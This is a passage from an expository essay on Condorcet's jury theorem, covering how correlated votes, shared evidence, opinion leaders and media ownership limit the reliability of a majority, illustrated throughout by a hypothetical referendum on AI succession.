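The reliability of a majority therefore depends on the distribution of specific competence. Ladha's *Information Pooling Through Majority-Rule Voting* (1995) examines particular distributions. Two of them come from drawing balls from an urn, where a white ball stands for a correct vote and a black ball for an error.

In the *hypergeometric* case, each ball stays out once drawn. Drawing a white ball makes the next one less likely to be white, so the votes are negatively correlated. In the *Pólya* case, each ball goes back with another of the same colour, so one correct vote makes the next vote more likely to be correct. Pivato describes both as simple models of contagion between opinions. He reports that as the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be correct in the hypergeometric case but not in the Pólya case, where a group is still more reliable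 than an individual.

In a Pólya urn model where drawing a white ball means voting correctly, suppose the urn starts with six white balls and three black ones. The first voter is right with probability 6/9, or about 0.667. A correct vote adds a white ball, so the second voter is then right with probability 7/10, or 0.7. A wrong vote adds a black ball, which lowers that probability to 0.6. Averaged over both cases, the second voter's probability of being right is also 2/3. Both voters are right with probability (2/3) × 0.7 = 0.467, compared with 0.444 if they were independent, so the correlation between their votes is ρ = 0.1.

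After many draws, the proportion of white balls settles at a value that varies from one run to the next, because the early draws have a lasting influence. This value represents specific competence and follows a Beta(6,3) distribution, a smooth curve between 0 and 1 with an average of 2/3 and a peak at about 0.71. The limiting reliability is the area under the curve to the right of one half. It equals the probability of getting at most five heads in eight tosses of a fair coin, which is 219/256, or about 0.855.

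For p = 2/3 the limit on correlation is 0.0625, and these voters exceed it. The bound guarantees them a reliability of only 5/9, about 0.56, which is worse than asking one voter. Yet holding the vote would in fact raise the probability of a correct decision from 0.667 to 0.855. Staying below the limit is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for a large majority to do at least as well as one voter.

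Most of the improvement comes from the first hundred or so voters. A group of 101 such voters is right with probability about 0.85, and expanding it to a billion raises that probability by only about 0.01. A citizens' assembly on AI succession would be almost as reliable as a world referendum if its members were as competent and as correlated as the wider public.

Changing the number of balls while keeping twice as many white ones as black changes the correlation but not p. With 20 white and 10 black balls, ρ is about 0.03 and the limiting reliability is 0.97. With two white balls and one black, ρ is 0.25 and the limiting reliability is 0.75. As ρ approaches one, the limiting reliability falls towards 0.667, the reliability of a single voter. This fits Ladha's finding that more correlation makes majorities less reliable. But that finding holds within a family of similar distributions, so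 we can't use it to compare the economists with voters whose competence follows a quite different pattern.

### The effective number of voters

People often summarise correlation by asking how many independent voters an electorate is worth. The *effective number of voters* is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The effective number of voters is the number of independent voters whose share of correct votes would vary as much as the actual group's. Among n independent voters who are each correct with probability p, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n, and a correlation of ρ between votes multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a group of 100 counts as about 9.2 independent voters and a group of 1,000 as about 9.9. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 in this case, however large the electorate.

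In the urn example, the effective number also predicts reliability well. Nine independent voters with p = 2/3 reach a correct majority with probability 0.855, and so do ten if they settle ties by tossing a coin. The following cases show that an effective number of ten does not always mean the reliability of ten independent voters. All of them have p = 0.667 and ρ = 0.1, and so the same effective number.

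| How specific competence varies over the class | Limiting reliability |
|---|---|
| 0.82 on half the problems, 0.52 on the other half | 1 |
| Beta(6,3) | 0.855 |
| 0.77 on two thirds of the problems, 0.46 on one third | 0.667 |
| 0.79 on 58% of the problems, 0.49 on 42% | 0.58 |

The third row describes voters who sometimes copy an opinion leader no more competent than themselves. The probability of copying is 0.32, since Karge shows that the correlation in such a model is the square of that probability. The electorate's decision is then right exactly when the leader is. In the last row, the majority in a large electorate does worse than one voter. We can construct a similar case for any p between one half and one and any correlation between the limit and one, so relaxing the limit requires an assumption about how specific competence varies.

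The effective number of voters measures how widely the vote share varies around its average, while the majority's reliability depends on how often that share falls below one half. If a billion voters on AI succession were worth ten independent ones, the electorate would be far less informative than its size suggests, but its majority could still be right 58% of the time or almost always.

The economist Serguei Kaniovski has studied the same difficulty in small groups. The probability that at least two of three voters are right equals three times the probability that both members of a given pair are right, minus twice the probability that all three are. Competence and pairwise correlation determine how often both members of a pair are right, but not how often all three voters are.

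Kaniovski (2013), in *Theorems for Exchangeable Binary Random Variables with Applications to Voting Theory*, gives an example with three voters who are each right with probability p = 0.75. If they are independent, the majority is correct with probability 0.844. If each pair has correlation ρ = 0.2 and there is no further dependence, this falls to 0.788. In that case all three are right together with probability 0.506, but the same p and ρ allow anything from 0.45 to 0.55. As that probability rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the probability of a correct majority falls from 0.90 to 0.70, so correlated voters can do better than independent ones or worse than a single voter. Kaniovski (2009), in *An invariance result for homogeneous juries with correlated votes*, proves that for juries of any size there are distributions in which the pairwise correlation makes no difference to the majority's reliability.

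One way to remove this uncertainty is to assume that all dependence is between pairs. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026) make this assumption in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* and find that adding jurors can make a correlated jury worse. Their formula implies that a majority of three does worse than one juror whenever ρ exceeds one third. They also model jurors who learn over time, beginning independent and becoming more correlated as a consensus forms. With the paper's baseline settings, juries of seven or more can end up more reliable than someone learning alone, but juries of three or five can't.

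Kaniovski and Zaigraev consider their model better suited to committees than to electorates, because its assumption that votes are correlated only in pairs forces the correlation ρ towards zero as the group grows. For 100,000 voters, ρ could be at most about 0.00002. A misleading report that reaches everybody makes large groups of voters wrong together, and a model limited to pairs leaves out this kind of dependence.

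### Friends and broadcasts

A large electorate can still be almost certain to be right if the correlation between most pairs of voters is close to zero. Pivato proves this for a wide range of voting rules. For majority rule, the result holds if the average covariance between voters shrinks towards zero as the population grows and average competence stays far enough above chance. Strong correlations are harmless if each voter has them with only a few others. Pivato shows that social networks can satisfy this condition if they are not too densely connected, and that deliberation preserves it if nobody is too influential.

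A weak influence on every voter can do more damage than strong influences among friends. Suppose 100 million people vote on AI succession, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with 150 friends and none with anyone else. The average correlation is less than one in a million, far below the limit for voters with p = 0.51, and the effective number of voters is about 1.3 million. Suppose instead that friends have no influence, but everyone watches the same broadcasts, which produce a correlation of 0.01 between every pair of voters. That correlation is about 26 times the limit, and the effective number of voters falls to 100.

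In real conversations, though, opinions spread beyond a circle of friends because people repeat what they hear. Braha and de Aguiar model this with voters who start with no information of their own and repeatedly copy the opinion of someone they encounter, either another voter or a committed leader who never changes position. Suppose the leaders on the correct side have a total weight of six and those on the wrong side a total weight of three. If voters listen only to leaders, each ends up right with probability 2/3, independently of the others, so the majority of a large electorate is almost certainly right.

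If voters in this model also copy one another when they talk, each is still right with probability 2/3. But the votes now follow the same Beta(6,3) distribution as the urn, and the majority's limiting reliability drops to 0.855.

A small amount of contrarianism has a worse effect. Suppose that in one encounter out of a hundred, a voter adopts the opposite of the opinion they hear. In an electorate of a million, individual competence then falls to about 0.5001, and the majority is right with probability 0.51. This happens because contrarians produce more opposition to a side as it gains support, which holds the electorate near an even split. The correlation between voters is only about 0.00005, too low to explain the result. Low correlation alone therefore doesn't show that an electorate is reliable, because whatever lowers the correlation may also destroy competence.

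Braha and de Aguiar then simulated 501 voters with an average of about eight contacts each. When a few people had very many contacts, votes were more correlated and majorities less reliable than in a random network. Correlation was lower and majorities did better when people mostly talked to their neighbours. In every network they tried, the majority was more reliable than a single voter after discussion, but less reliable than it would have been if voters had listened only to the leaders.

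These voters copy opinions without weighing reasons, so the model omits the main way discussion might make people more competent. It still suggests that a debate about AI succession would preserve more independent judgment if people talked mostly with their neighbours than if most of them followed the same few popular commentators.

The results also depend on the leaders on the correct side having more influence. If the weights were reversed, with three on the correct side and six on the wrong one, the correlation between voters who copied one another would still be 0.1 and the effective number of voters would still be ten, but the limiting reliability would be 37/256, or about 0.14.

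## How reliable can a large electorate be when its evidence is shared?

Urn and opinion-leader models are a convenient way to represent correlated votes, but they explain little about where the correlation comes from. In a courtroom the source is clear, because every juror hears the same testimony. Dietrich and List modeled such a jury in 2004. In their model, as the jury grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the shared evidence points to the truth, which is usually less than one.

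### A jury with one body of evidence

Dietrich and List first imagine jurors who each look at the crime scene from a different angle and find a separate piece of evidence. Every extra juror then brings new information, and Condorcet's conclusion may hold. But real jurors review one body of evidence, which doesn't grow with the jury. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, adding jurors doesn't add evidence that could show how it got there.

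The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. One arrow runs from the state (guilt or innocence) to the body of evidence, and others run from the evidence to each vote. No arrow runs directly from the state to a vote, so the state affects the votes only through the evidence, and the votes are independent once we fix the evidence. "Evidence" here covers everything the jurors are exposed to together, including their deliberation and whether the defendant smiles in court.

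The model also defines competence differently. For each possible body of evidence, it assumes an ideal interpretation, which is the verdict of an observer who doesn't know the truth but reads the evidence as well as anyone could. A juror is competent if they are more likely than not to reach the same verdict. The probability might be 0.95 when the evidence is overwhelming and 0.55 when it is confusing. Even the ideal observer can be wrong, and would probably convict an innocent owner of the hair who had no alibi.

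Dietrich and List prove that, as the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer. The majority's probability of being correct therefore approaches the ideal observer's. Majority voting cancels out voters' mistakes in reading the evidence, but it can't correct for misleading evidence.

Suppose the evidence about AI succession points to the right answer with probability 0.8, whichever answer that is, and each voter independently reads it as the ideal observer would with probability 0.6. A single voter is then right with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The majority of 101 voters is right with probability 0.79, and no electorate can do better than 0.80. A billion such voters are therefore about as reliable as one ideal observer, which is still useful because nobody knows who the ideal observer is.

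A famous success of collective judgment also relied on shared evidence. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) retells how the statistician Francis Galton collected about 800 guesses of an ox's weight at an English fair. The guesses varied a lot, but the middle one was 1,207 pounds, close to the true weight of 1,198. Everyone had looked at the same animal, and their errors in judging it largely cancelled out. If the ox had been much heavier than it looked, most of the guesses would have been too low, and collecting another 800 would not have corrected the error.

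The model optimistically assumes that voters lean towards the ideal interpretation of every possible body of evidence, which rules out evidence that most people misread. People might well misread evidence about AI, for example by taking fluent language as a sign of good intentions. If most voters misread the evidence in one case out of ten, whether or not it pointed to the truth, the limiting reliability in this example would fall from 0.80 to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The second term covers cases in which the evidence is misleading but most voters reach the right answer by misreading it.

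### How much confidence a verdict can justify

So far we have asked how often the majority is right. A judge faces the reverse question of how likely the defendant is to be guilty, given that the jury has voted to convict. Dietrich and List suppose the law allows a conviction only if this probability exceeds some threshold, such as 0.95, that represents the absence of reasonable doubt.

For the succession vote, let r be the probability that "yes" is correct before anyone votes. Let a be the probability that the evidence points to "yes" if "yes" is correct, and b the probability that it points to "no" if "no" is correct. As the number of voters grows, confidence in "yes" after a "yes" majority approaches

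ra / (ra + (1 − r)(1 − b)).

This is the probability that "yes" is correct given that the evidence points to "yes". The number of voters does not appear in the formula. If this probability is at or below the threshold for conviction in a criminal trial, even a unanimous jury of ten million can't establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

With r = 0.5 and a = b = 0.8, the limit is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. Confidence approaches this limit quickly. If each voter reads the evidence correctly with probability 0.6, the justified confidence in "yes" is 0.73 when "yes" leads by five votes and 0.7999 when it leads by 21. If the evidence could never mislead, the same leads would justify confidence of 0.88 and 0.9998. After the first few dozen votes in this model, an observer would learn almost nothing more from a referendum about whether AI should succeed humanity.

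The figure of 0.8 holds only if "yes" and "no" start out equally likely and the evidence is equally reliable whichever is correct. An observer who initially gave "yes" a probability of 0.1 would raise it to 0.31 after a "yes" majority. The direction in which the evidence tends to err also matters. Suppose that reports about AI favour "yes" in 95% of the cases where "yes" is correct, but also in half of the cases where "no" is correct. From an even start, a "yes" result then justifies a confidence of only 0.66, while a "no" result justifies 0.91, because the reports rarely favour "no" when "yes" is correct.

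In the simplest version of the model, in which all evidence is equally easy to read, a landslide counts for no more than a narrow win. In a very large jury, the share of votes for the winning side settles near the voters' competence, say 60%, and Dietrich and List show that such a result justifies the same confidence as unanimity.

A landslide can justify more confidence than a narrow majority if some bodies of evidence are clearer than others. Suppose half of the possible bodies of evidence are clear, split the voters 95 to 5, and mislead one time in twenty. The other half are confusing, split the voters 55 to 45, and mislead seven times in twenty. The evidence still points the right way 80% of the time overall. But if both answers start out equally likely to be right, a 95% vote for "yes" justifies a confidence of 0.95, while a 55% vote justifies only 0.65. Under these assumptions, it would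 make sense to require a large supermajority for AI succession. That rule would achieve much less if evidence that persuades nearly everyone misled as often as evidence that divides voters, as it might if voters agreed because they had all heard the same claim.

People are not good at making such allowances. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* mentions experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as if they were independent. People who reasoned this way about a succession vote would take a big majority as much stronger evidence than it is.

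The model also implies that someone who knows all the shared evidence and reads it ideally should ignore the result of the vote. The state affects the votes only through the evidence, so that person learns nothing more about the state from the votes. The count is useful to people who have not seen the evidence or who doubt their own reading of it, which would include most voters and officials on a question as hard as succession.

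### Four kinds of independence

In this model, votes are independent once we hold the evidence fixed. Under other causal arrangements, we have to hold other things fixed. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish four kinds of independence and prove which arrangements guarantee each. All four results assume that no opinion causes another, and a secret ballot can ensure this for votes.

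| Opinions are independent given … | Guaranteed if … |
|---|---|
| nothing | the opinions have no common causes |
| the state | the state is their only common cause |
| their common causes | no further condition |
| the problem (the state and all common causes) | the state is not an effect of several people's opinions, or of private causes of those opinions |

Independence given the common causes needs the weakest assumptions, but it can't serve directly as a premise of a jury theorem. Such theorems are about whether voters are right independently of one another, and independent votes don't guarantee that. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example that amounts to two people who each vote by tossing a fair coin, where the correct answer is "yes" if both vote "yes" and "no" otherwise. Their votes are independent, and each person is right with probability 3/4. But both are right with probability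 1/2, rather than the 9/16 it would be if their successes were independent too.

The trouble disappears if the facts we fix include the state, meaning which answer is correct. Being right then means voting for that answer, so if the votes are independent, the voters' successes are too. Independence given the problem fixes both the state and the common causes, so it is realistic and usable in a jury theorem. Independence given the state alone is also usable, but it rarely holds.

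The condition in the last row of the table rules out self-fulfilling prophecies. If enough people expect a bank to collapse, they withdraw their money and it collapses. A succession vote could be self-fulfilling too. Suppose AI successors would treat the remaining humans well only if most people had welcomed them. The vote would then partly create the fact it was meant to discover, and there would be no independent answer for the majority to get right.

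### An outcome that lies in the future

In a trial, the crime comes first and leaves traces, so the fact the jury must judge causes the evidence. If the correct answer on AI succession depends on how succession would turn out, it depends on a future outcome, which cannot cause anything people read, believe or vote for today.

Votes can still be informative about the future if something in the present influences both. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a murder trial in which the jurors learn that the defendant bought cyanide. The purchase is a cause of both the poisoning, which it made possible, and the jurors' suspicion of guilt. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* gives another example, in which people in central London look at the sky above them to judge whether the streets are wet in Windsor, some miles away. The weather over south-east England causes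 both the wet streets and people's judgments, though the streets don't cause the judgments.

In a vote on succession, the counterpart of the weather would be present facts, such as how AI systems work, whether they can have experiences, and how reliably people can shape their aims. These facts influence what researchers observe and what the public hears, as well as what would happen if AI took humanity's place.

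The limit on reliability still holds after this change. Its proof requires that the votes be independent given the evidence and connected to the state only through the evidence. Both conditions still hold if present facts separately produce the evidence and the future outcome. The votes also remain independent given the problem, because the voters' opinions do not affect the outcome.

However, even evidence that describes the present accurately can now mislead voters, because later events may turn out differently from what the present suggests. Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that present facts favour the outcome that will occur, and a 0.85 probability that the evidence describes those facts correctly, whichever outcome they favour. The evidence then points to the right answer with probability 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78. Even flawless evidence about the present would only raise this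 to 0.9.

The *Stanford Encyclopedia* calls this problem underdetermination. If everything that influences the voters is compatible with either answer, a majority of any size can be wrong. The entry's main exception is a vote among mathematicians on whether a conjecture is true, because logic already settles the answer. Predicting how AI would govern the future is more like forecasting the weather far ahead than like judging a conjecture.

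### Easy and hard problems

Dietrich and List's theorem works only if there is an ideal way to read each body of evidence and most people lean towards it. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann drop this assumption. They call a problem easy if specific competence on it is above one half and difficult if it is below. They don't need to say whether people fail on difficult problems because the evidence is bad, they misread it, or conditions such as the weather impair their judgment.

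Their theorem has two premises, independence given the problem and a tendency to competence. The second means that specific competence is at least as likely to lie any given distance above one half as the same distance below it. For example, a competence of 0.6 must be at least as common as one of 0.4. The theorem also assumes that all voters have the same specific competence on any one problem.

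From these premises it follows that larger groups are at least as reliable as smaller ones, and that the limiting reliability is

P(easy) + ½ P(borderline),

where a borderline problem is one on which specific competence is exactly one half, so that a majority does no better than a coin toss. If 70% of problems are easy, 20% difficult and 10% borderline, the limiting reliability is 0.75.

Condorcet's assumption that general competence exceeds one half is too weak, as the example of the economists who predict recessions shows. Each economist is right 74% of the time, but a huge majority of them is right only 50% of the time. They lack a tendency to competence because their specific competence is 0.49 on half of all problems and never 0.51.

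Even when most problems are easy, enlarging a group can make it less reliable. Suppose voters are right with probability 0.9 on 80% of problems and 0.4 on the other 20%. One voter is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 84.8% of the time, and a majority of five is right 85.7% of the time. Five is the best size here. Reliability then falls back towards 80% as the group grows, so a world referendum would do no better than one randomly chosen person. The first few extra voters correct one another's occasional mistakes on easy problems. Once the group has nearly eliminated those mistakes, extra voters mainly make it more likely to be wrong on the difficult problems.

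A simpler theorem in *Independent Opinions?* treats every problem as either easy, with a specific competence of p, or hard, with the symmetric value 1 − p. Reliability rises with group size if most problems are easy, falls if most are hard, and stays at one half if there are equally many of each. Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the assumption that most are easy by arguing that people who found themselves wrong more often than right could start reversing their judgments. That defence requires a record of past successes and failures, which nobody has for AI succession.

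### Why larger groups still do better

A larger electorate is more reliable overall, even though it is more certain to fail on the difficult problems, because its gains on easy problems can exactly offset its losses on difficult ones. If an easy problem has a specific competence of 0.6 and a difficult one has 0.4, the two are equally far from one half. A group of any odd size is then as likely to be right on the easy problem as it is to be wrong on the difficult one, so its average reliability over the pair is always one half.

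Tendency to competence means that every difficult problem has an easy partner of this kind, and some easy problems may be left over. On the leftover problems, adding voters makes the majority more reliable, as in Condorcet's theorem, and no difficult problem offsets the gain.

Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate their premise with this distribution of specific competence:

| Specific competence | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
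|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of problems | 10% | 20% | 35% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

General competence is 0.57. Of the problems, 70% can be paired off, and a group of any size is right on these half the time, which contributes 0.35 to its reliability. The remaining 30% are all easy. A single voter is right on most of them, and the majority in a very large group is right on practically all of them, which contributes almost 0.30. Reliability rises from 0.57 for one voter to 0.587 for three and 0.647 for 101, and it approaches 0.65 as the group grows.

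Reliability stops growing if extra voters have no errors to correct. Dietrich's perfectly rational voters, for example, would all vote the same way, so a billion of them are exactly as reliable as one. Tendency to competence guarantees that adding voters does not lower reliability on average, but adding them raises it only when people sometimes misjudge evidence that most others read correctly.

In Condorcet's theorem, it hardly matters how competent voters are, as long as each is slightly better than a coin toss and there are enough of them. When voters share evidence, their competence limits how reliable the electorate can be, and Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that education and deliberation matter more than the classical theorem suggests. For a huge electorate, though, reliability on each problem depends on whether specific competence exceeds one half, not by how much. Raising it from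 0.6 to 0.9 on easy problems would leave the limiting reliability unchanged. If education raised it to 0.55 on the fifth of the problems in the table where it is now 0.4, general competence would increase by just 0.03, but the limiting reliability would rise from 0.65 to 0.85.

Deliberation can have this effect by spreading evidence that only some people have. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, identify three failures of voting that successful deliberation reduces. Majorities give too much weight to widespread evidence, ignore that some people have more evidence than others, and miss conclusions that follow only when people combine what they know. For example, a news story that a hundred million voters have seen can sway a hundred million votes, while an important laboratory result known to a thousand researchers can sway only a thousand. An electorate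 may therefore be less reliable than its members' combined evidence would allow. They find that deliberation usually helps, but they identify four kinds of case in which it makes majorities less reliable.

### Voters nobody can tell apart

To apply the theorem as stated, we have to imagine a complete list of the voters' common causes. Dietrich and Spiekermann also prove a version that needs no such list and assumes only that voters are interchangeable, as in Ladha's theorem.

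The number that de Finetti's theorem supplies then replaces specific competence. If it tends to exceed one half in the sense defined above, larger groups are again at least as reliable as smaller ones, and the formula for limiting reliability is the same.

This version covers more cases than Ladha's 1993 theorem. Ladha assumed that the number followed one of three kinds of distribution: a symmetric distribution with a single peak and an average above one half, a distribution confined to values above one half, or a beta distribution with an average above one half. All three have a tendency to exceed one half, so each is a special case of Dietrich and Spiekermann's assumption. Dietrich and Spiekermann's conclusion is also stronger, because they show that reliability never falls from one odd-sized group to the next larger one, while Ladha compared the majority only with a single voter.

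*Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) proves that, in the beta case, the majority of a very large electorate is always more reliable than a single voter, as it was in the urn example.

Real voters differ in how often they are right. But an observer who knows nothing about individual voters can assign each the same probability of being right, having no reason to expect more from one than from another. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* points out that the group's reliability then depends on what the observer knows about it, and is no longer an objective feature of the group. An official who learned which voters were better informed would have to revise the estimate, even though nobody's vote had changed.

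### What an irreversible choice demands

A reliability of 0.8 would be excellent for most political decisions, since governments can often correct their mistakes. Whether it is good enough for a decision that nobody can reverse depends on how much worse one kind of mistake would be than the other.

Legal scholars have studied this question for criminal trials. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) argues that judges should minimise the expected harm from injustice, and derives from this how confident a judge must be before finding someone guilty. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. According to *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018), many people take this to mean that jurors should convict only if they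 are at least ten elevenths (about 91%) certain.

The same arithmetic applies to succession. Suppose that, compared with the result of voting "no", a right "yes" gains 1 and a wrong "yes" loses 9. With confidence q that "yes" is right, the expected value of "yes" is q − 9(1 − q), which is positive only if q exceeds 0.9. If shared evidence limits confidence to 0.8, the expected value is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. The expected loss from carrying out the majority's "yes" is then as large as the gain from a right "yes", whether the majority is a hundred people or several billion.

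The required confidence rises with the harm a mistake would do. The last column of this table shows how much confidence in "yes" an observer needs *before* the vote so that a "yes" result raises it to the threshold, if the evidence points the right way with probability 0.8 in either state.

| Cost of a wrong "yes", relative to the gain from a right one | Confidence needed | Confidence needed before the vote |
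|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

In the bottom row, the vote adds very little. Someone who needs to be 99% sure and is already 96% sure before the vote has learned most of what they know from other sources. If they started at 50%, a "yes" vote could make them 99% sure only if the evidence misled people less than once in a hundred times.

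A threshold of 0.9 doesn't mean there will be nine mistaken refusals for every mistaken handover. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios* warns against the corresponding inference in criminal law. In the succession example, if confidence can never rise above 0.8, a decision-maker who requires 0.9 will always refuse. There will be no mistaken handovers, and every case in which "yes" was correct will end in a mistaken refusal.

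The ratio of nine is only an illustration, and people who disagree about succession would disagree about the ratio too. If someone believes a worthy AI successor would achieve far more than humanity ever could, they might think wrongly refusing succession is as bad as wrongly accepting it. For that person, a confidence of 0.5 is enough, and evidence that is right 80% of the time provides it. Someone who regards the end of human control as the worst possible loss might not accept even 0.99. Jury theorems give the probability that a majority is right, but they don't establish which of these people has judged the stakes correctly.

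Simple majority rule takes no account of the stakes either. If people vote for whichever answer they think is more likely to be right, "yes" wins even when the evidence favors it only slightly. The ballot could instead ask people to vote "yes" only if they were more than 90% confident that succession would go well. An electorate that read the evidence well would then reject succession if the best available reading of the evidence justified only 80% confidence.

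Rejecting succession would also leave people free to vote again. A second vote on the same evidence would add almost nothing, since the first would already be about as reliable as that evidence allows. It would be worth holding only if people had learned something new in the meantime.

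## How far do voters' views about AI come from the same media and experts?

In Dietrich and List's model, every voter examines the shared evidence directly. On a question like AI succession, many people would instead start from someone else's conclusion, such as a columnist's or a famous researcher's. How much harm this can do depends on how often voters adopt such conclusions and on whether different media outlets and experts tend to be wrong at the same time.

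### Following a leader

Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, introduced a simple model of voters who copy an *opinion leader*. The leader forms a view but doesn't vote. Each voter copies that view with probability r and otherwise judges independently of the leader and the other voters, with probability p of being right. In the original version, the leader is also right with probability p.

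If the leader is right, copying only adds to the correct majority. If the leader is wrong, everyone who copies is wrong too, and a voter can be right only by judging alone and judging correctly, which has probability (1 − r)p. The majority of a large electorate is still right if this exceeds one half, that is, if

r < 1 − 1/(2p).

Suppose each voter copies an opinion leader with probability r and otherwise judges independently, with probability p = 0.6 of being right. The threshold above which a wrong leader makes the majority wrong is then r = 1/6. If 100 million of these voters decide on AI succession and the leader is wrong, about 50.4% of them vote correctly at r = 0.16 and about 49.8% at r = 0.17. Random variation in that share is only about 0.005 percentage points, so the majority is almost certainly right at r = 0.16 and almost certainly wrong at r = 0.17. As r passes the threshold,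 the majority's limiting reliability in large electorates drops from 1 to the leader's own competence, which is 0.6 if the leader is no better than the voters. The result is the same whether all voters copy one time in six or a sixth of them always copy and the rest never do.

The share of voters who must follow a leader for that leader to mislead the electorate is about 9% for p = 0.55 and one third for p = 0.75. This threshold stays below one half however competent the voters are. For p = 0.51 it is about 2%, so a leader followed by one voter in forty can mislead a barely competent electorate.

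Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, derive the threshold in a more general setting, with voters of unequal competence, any number of alternatives, and a leader who may be more or less competent than the voters. The leader's competence doesn't affect the threshold, only how often the leader is wrong and so how often a strong following does damage. In their model, the leader can be any outside influence, such as a lobbyist or pundit. In a vote on AI succession, a news story that every voter had read could play the same part.

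Karge showed that when the leader and voters are equally competent, the correlation between votes is r², where r is the rate at which voters copy the leader. A rate of one sixth therefore gives a correlation of 1/36, or about 0.028. This is exactly the limit given by Ladha's bound at p = 0.6, and the two results agree for every other value of p. In this model, a large electorate loses its whole advantage over a single voter as soon as the correlation passes the limit. The square helps explain why such small correlations matter, since a correlation of 0.01 already means that voters copy the leader one time in ten.

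If the leader's competence is c, a voter's overall competence becomes m = rc + (1 − r)p, and Karge finds that the correlation is

ρ = r²c(1 − c) / (m(1 − m)).

Suppose voters who would each be right with probability 0.6 on their own copy the same expert half the time, and the expert is right with probability 0.9. Copying raises each voter's competence to 0.75 and creates a correlation of 0.12 between any two votes. But the majority in a large electorate is now right only when the expert is, so its reliability falls from nearly 1 to 0.9.

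The opposite happens if people judge slightly worse than a coin toss on their own. With p = 0.45, the majority in a large electorate would almost always be wrong if voters ignored the expert. If they copied the expert more than about 9% of the time, the majority would be right whenever the expert was. So how much reason an electorate has to follow experts on AI depends on how well it would do without them.

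### Deference without dependence

In *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, Estlund (1994) argued that the presence of an opinion leader doesn't easily rule the independence of votes in or out, although several authors had assumed that common influences settle the question. Under certain conditions, he argued, deference to leaders can make individuals more competent without violating independence, and so make the group more competent too.

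This can happen if we drop the assumption, made in the calculations above, that voters' own judgment is equally good whether the leader is right or wrong. Suppose the leader is right on 80% of problems, and voters judging alone do no better on these than a coin toss. On the other 20%, each voter judging alone is right with probability 0.75. Without the leader, voters' general competence is 0.55, and a majority vote in a large electorate is right 60% of the time.

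Now suppose each voter copies the leader one time in five. When the leader is right, a voter is right with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. When the leader is wrong, the probability is 0.8 × 0.75, which is also 0.6. The voters' chance of being right no longer varies across problems, so their votes are independent. Their general competence also rises, and the majority of a large electorate is almost certainly right.

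Something similar could happen with AI succession if experts were reliable on technical questions but had a blind spot about values and the public did not. But the result depends on how often voters defer. If the voters in the example copied the leader two times in five, each would be right with probability 0.45 when the leader was wrong, and the limiting reliability would fall to 0.8. Estlund refutes the general claim that leaders destroy independence, but gives no reason to expect real voters to defer by the right amount.

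A less delicate remedy is to have more opinion leaders. Karge and colleagues credit *Courts of many minds* (Spiekermann and Goodin, 2012), which discusses how courts should interpret constitutions, with the argument that several leaders are better for a group than one. When each part of the electorate follows a different leader, the leaders' errors can cancel out. This depends less on the number of leaders than on how many of them could be right while the others are wrong. Leaders who are always wrong together do as much damage as a single leader whom everyone follows.

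### Who supplies the news

People increasingly get their news on platforms that carry many publishers. According to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026), the Reuters Institute's latest Digital News Report found that 30% of people worldwide name social media and video networks as their main source of news, up from 22% five years ago. Pew Research Center's *Americans turn to news organizations, search engines and social media* reports a December 2025 survey on where Americans go first when news breaks. In that survey, 36% named a preferred news organisation, 28% a search engine, 19% social media and only 5% friends, family or acquaintances. Few Americans yet get news from chatbots. In an August 2025 Pew survey, 9% of American adults did so at least sometimes. Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) reports that 7% told Gallup in May 2026 that they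 relied on AI tools for news a great deal or a fair amount.

These surveys asked about news in general, so they are only a rough guide to where people learn about AI. It is also unclear whether the move to social media means voters share more sources than they used to. Personalized feeds can show two neighbours different things, which would make their errors less alike, but they can also show a hundred million people the same clip.

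Many digital news outlets share an owner. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, traced the owners of 9,761 outlets and combined this with estimates of web traffic. In the 42 countries with the best data, the four largest owners typically receive 72% of the traffic. The typical market is about as concentrated as one split equally among six owners. Even in Britain, which has 215 owners, the BBC alone receives 40% of the traffic. In October 2026, CBS News and CNN came under the same owner when Paramount Skydance bought Warner Bros. Discovery.

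Suppose six media owners have equally large audiences, and each acts as the opinion leader for its own. Voters copy their leader half the time and otherwise decide for themselves, with a 0.6 probability of being right. Each leader is also right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The majority of a large electorate is then right if at least three of the six leaders are, which happens 82% of the time. With one leader for all voters, the majority would be right 60% of the time.

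Six is a crude estimate of the number of independent leaders. Outlets under one owner may take different lines on AI, and Carragher and Carley measured ownership rather than content. They did find that journalists report more pressure from owners in countries where ownership is more concentrated. But if all six owners carry the same agency report about a new AI system, they count as a single leader for that report.

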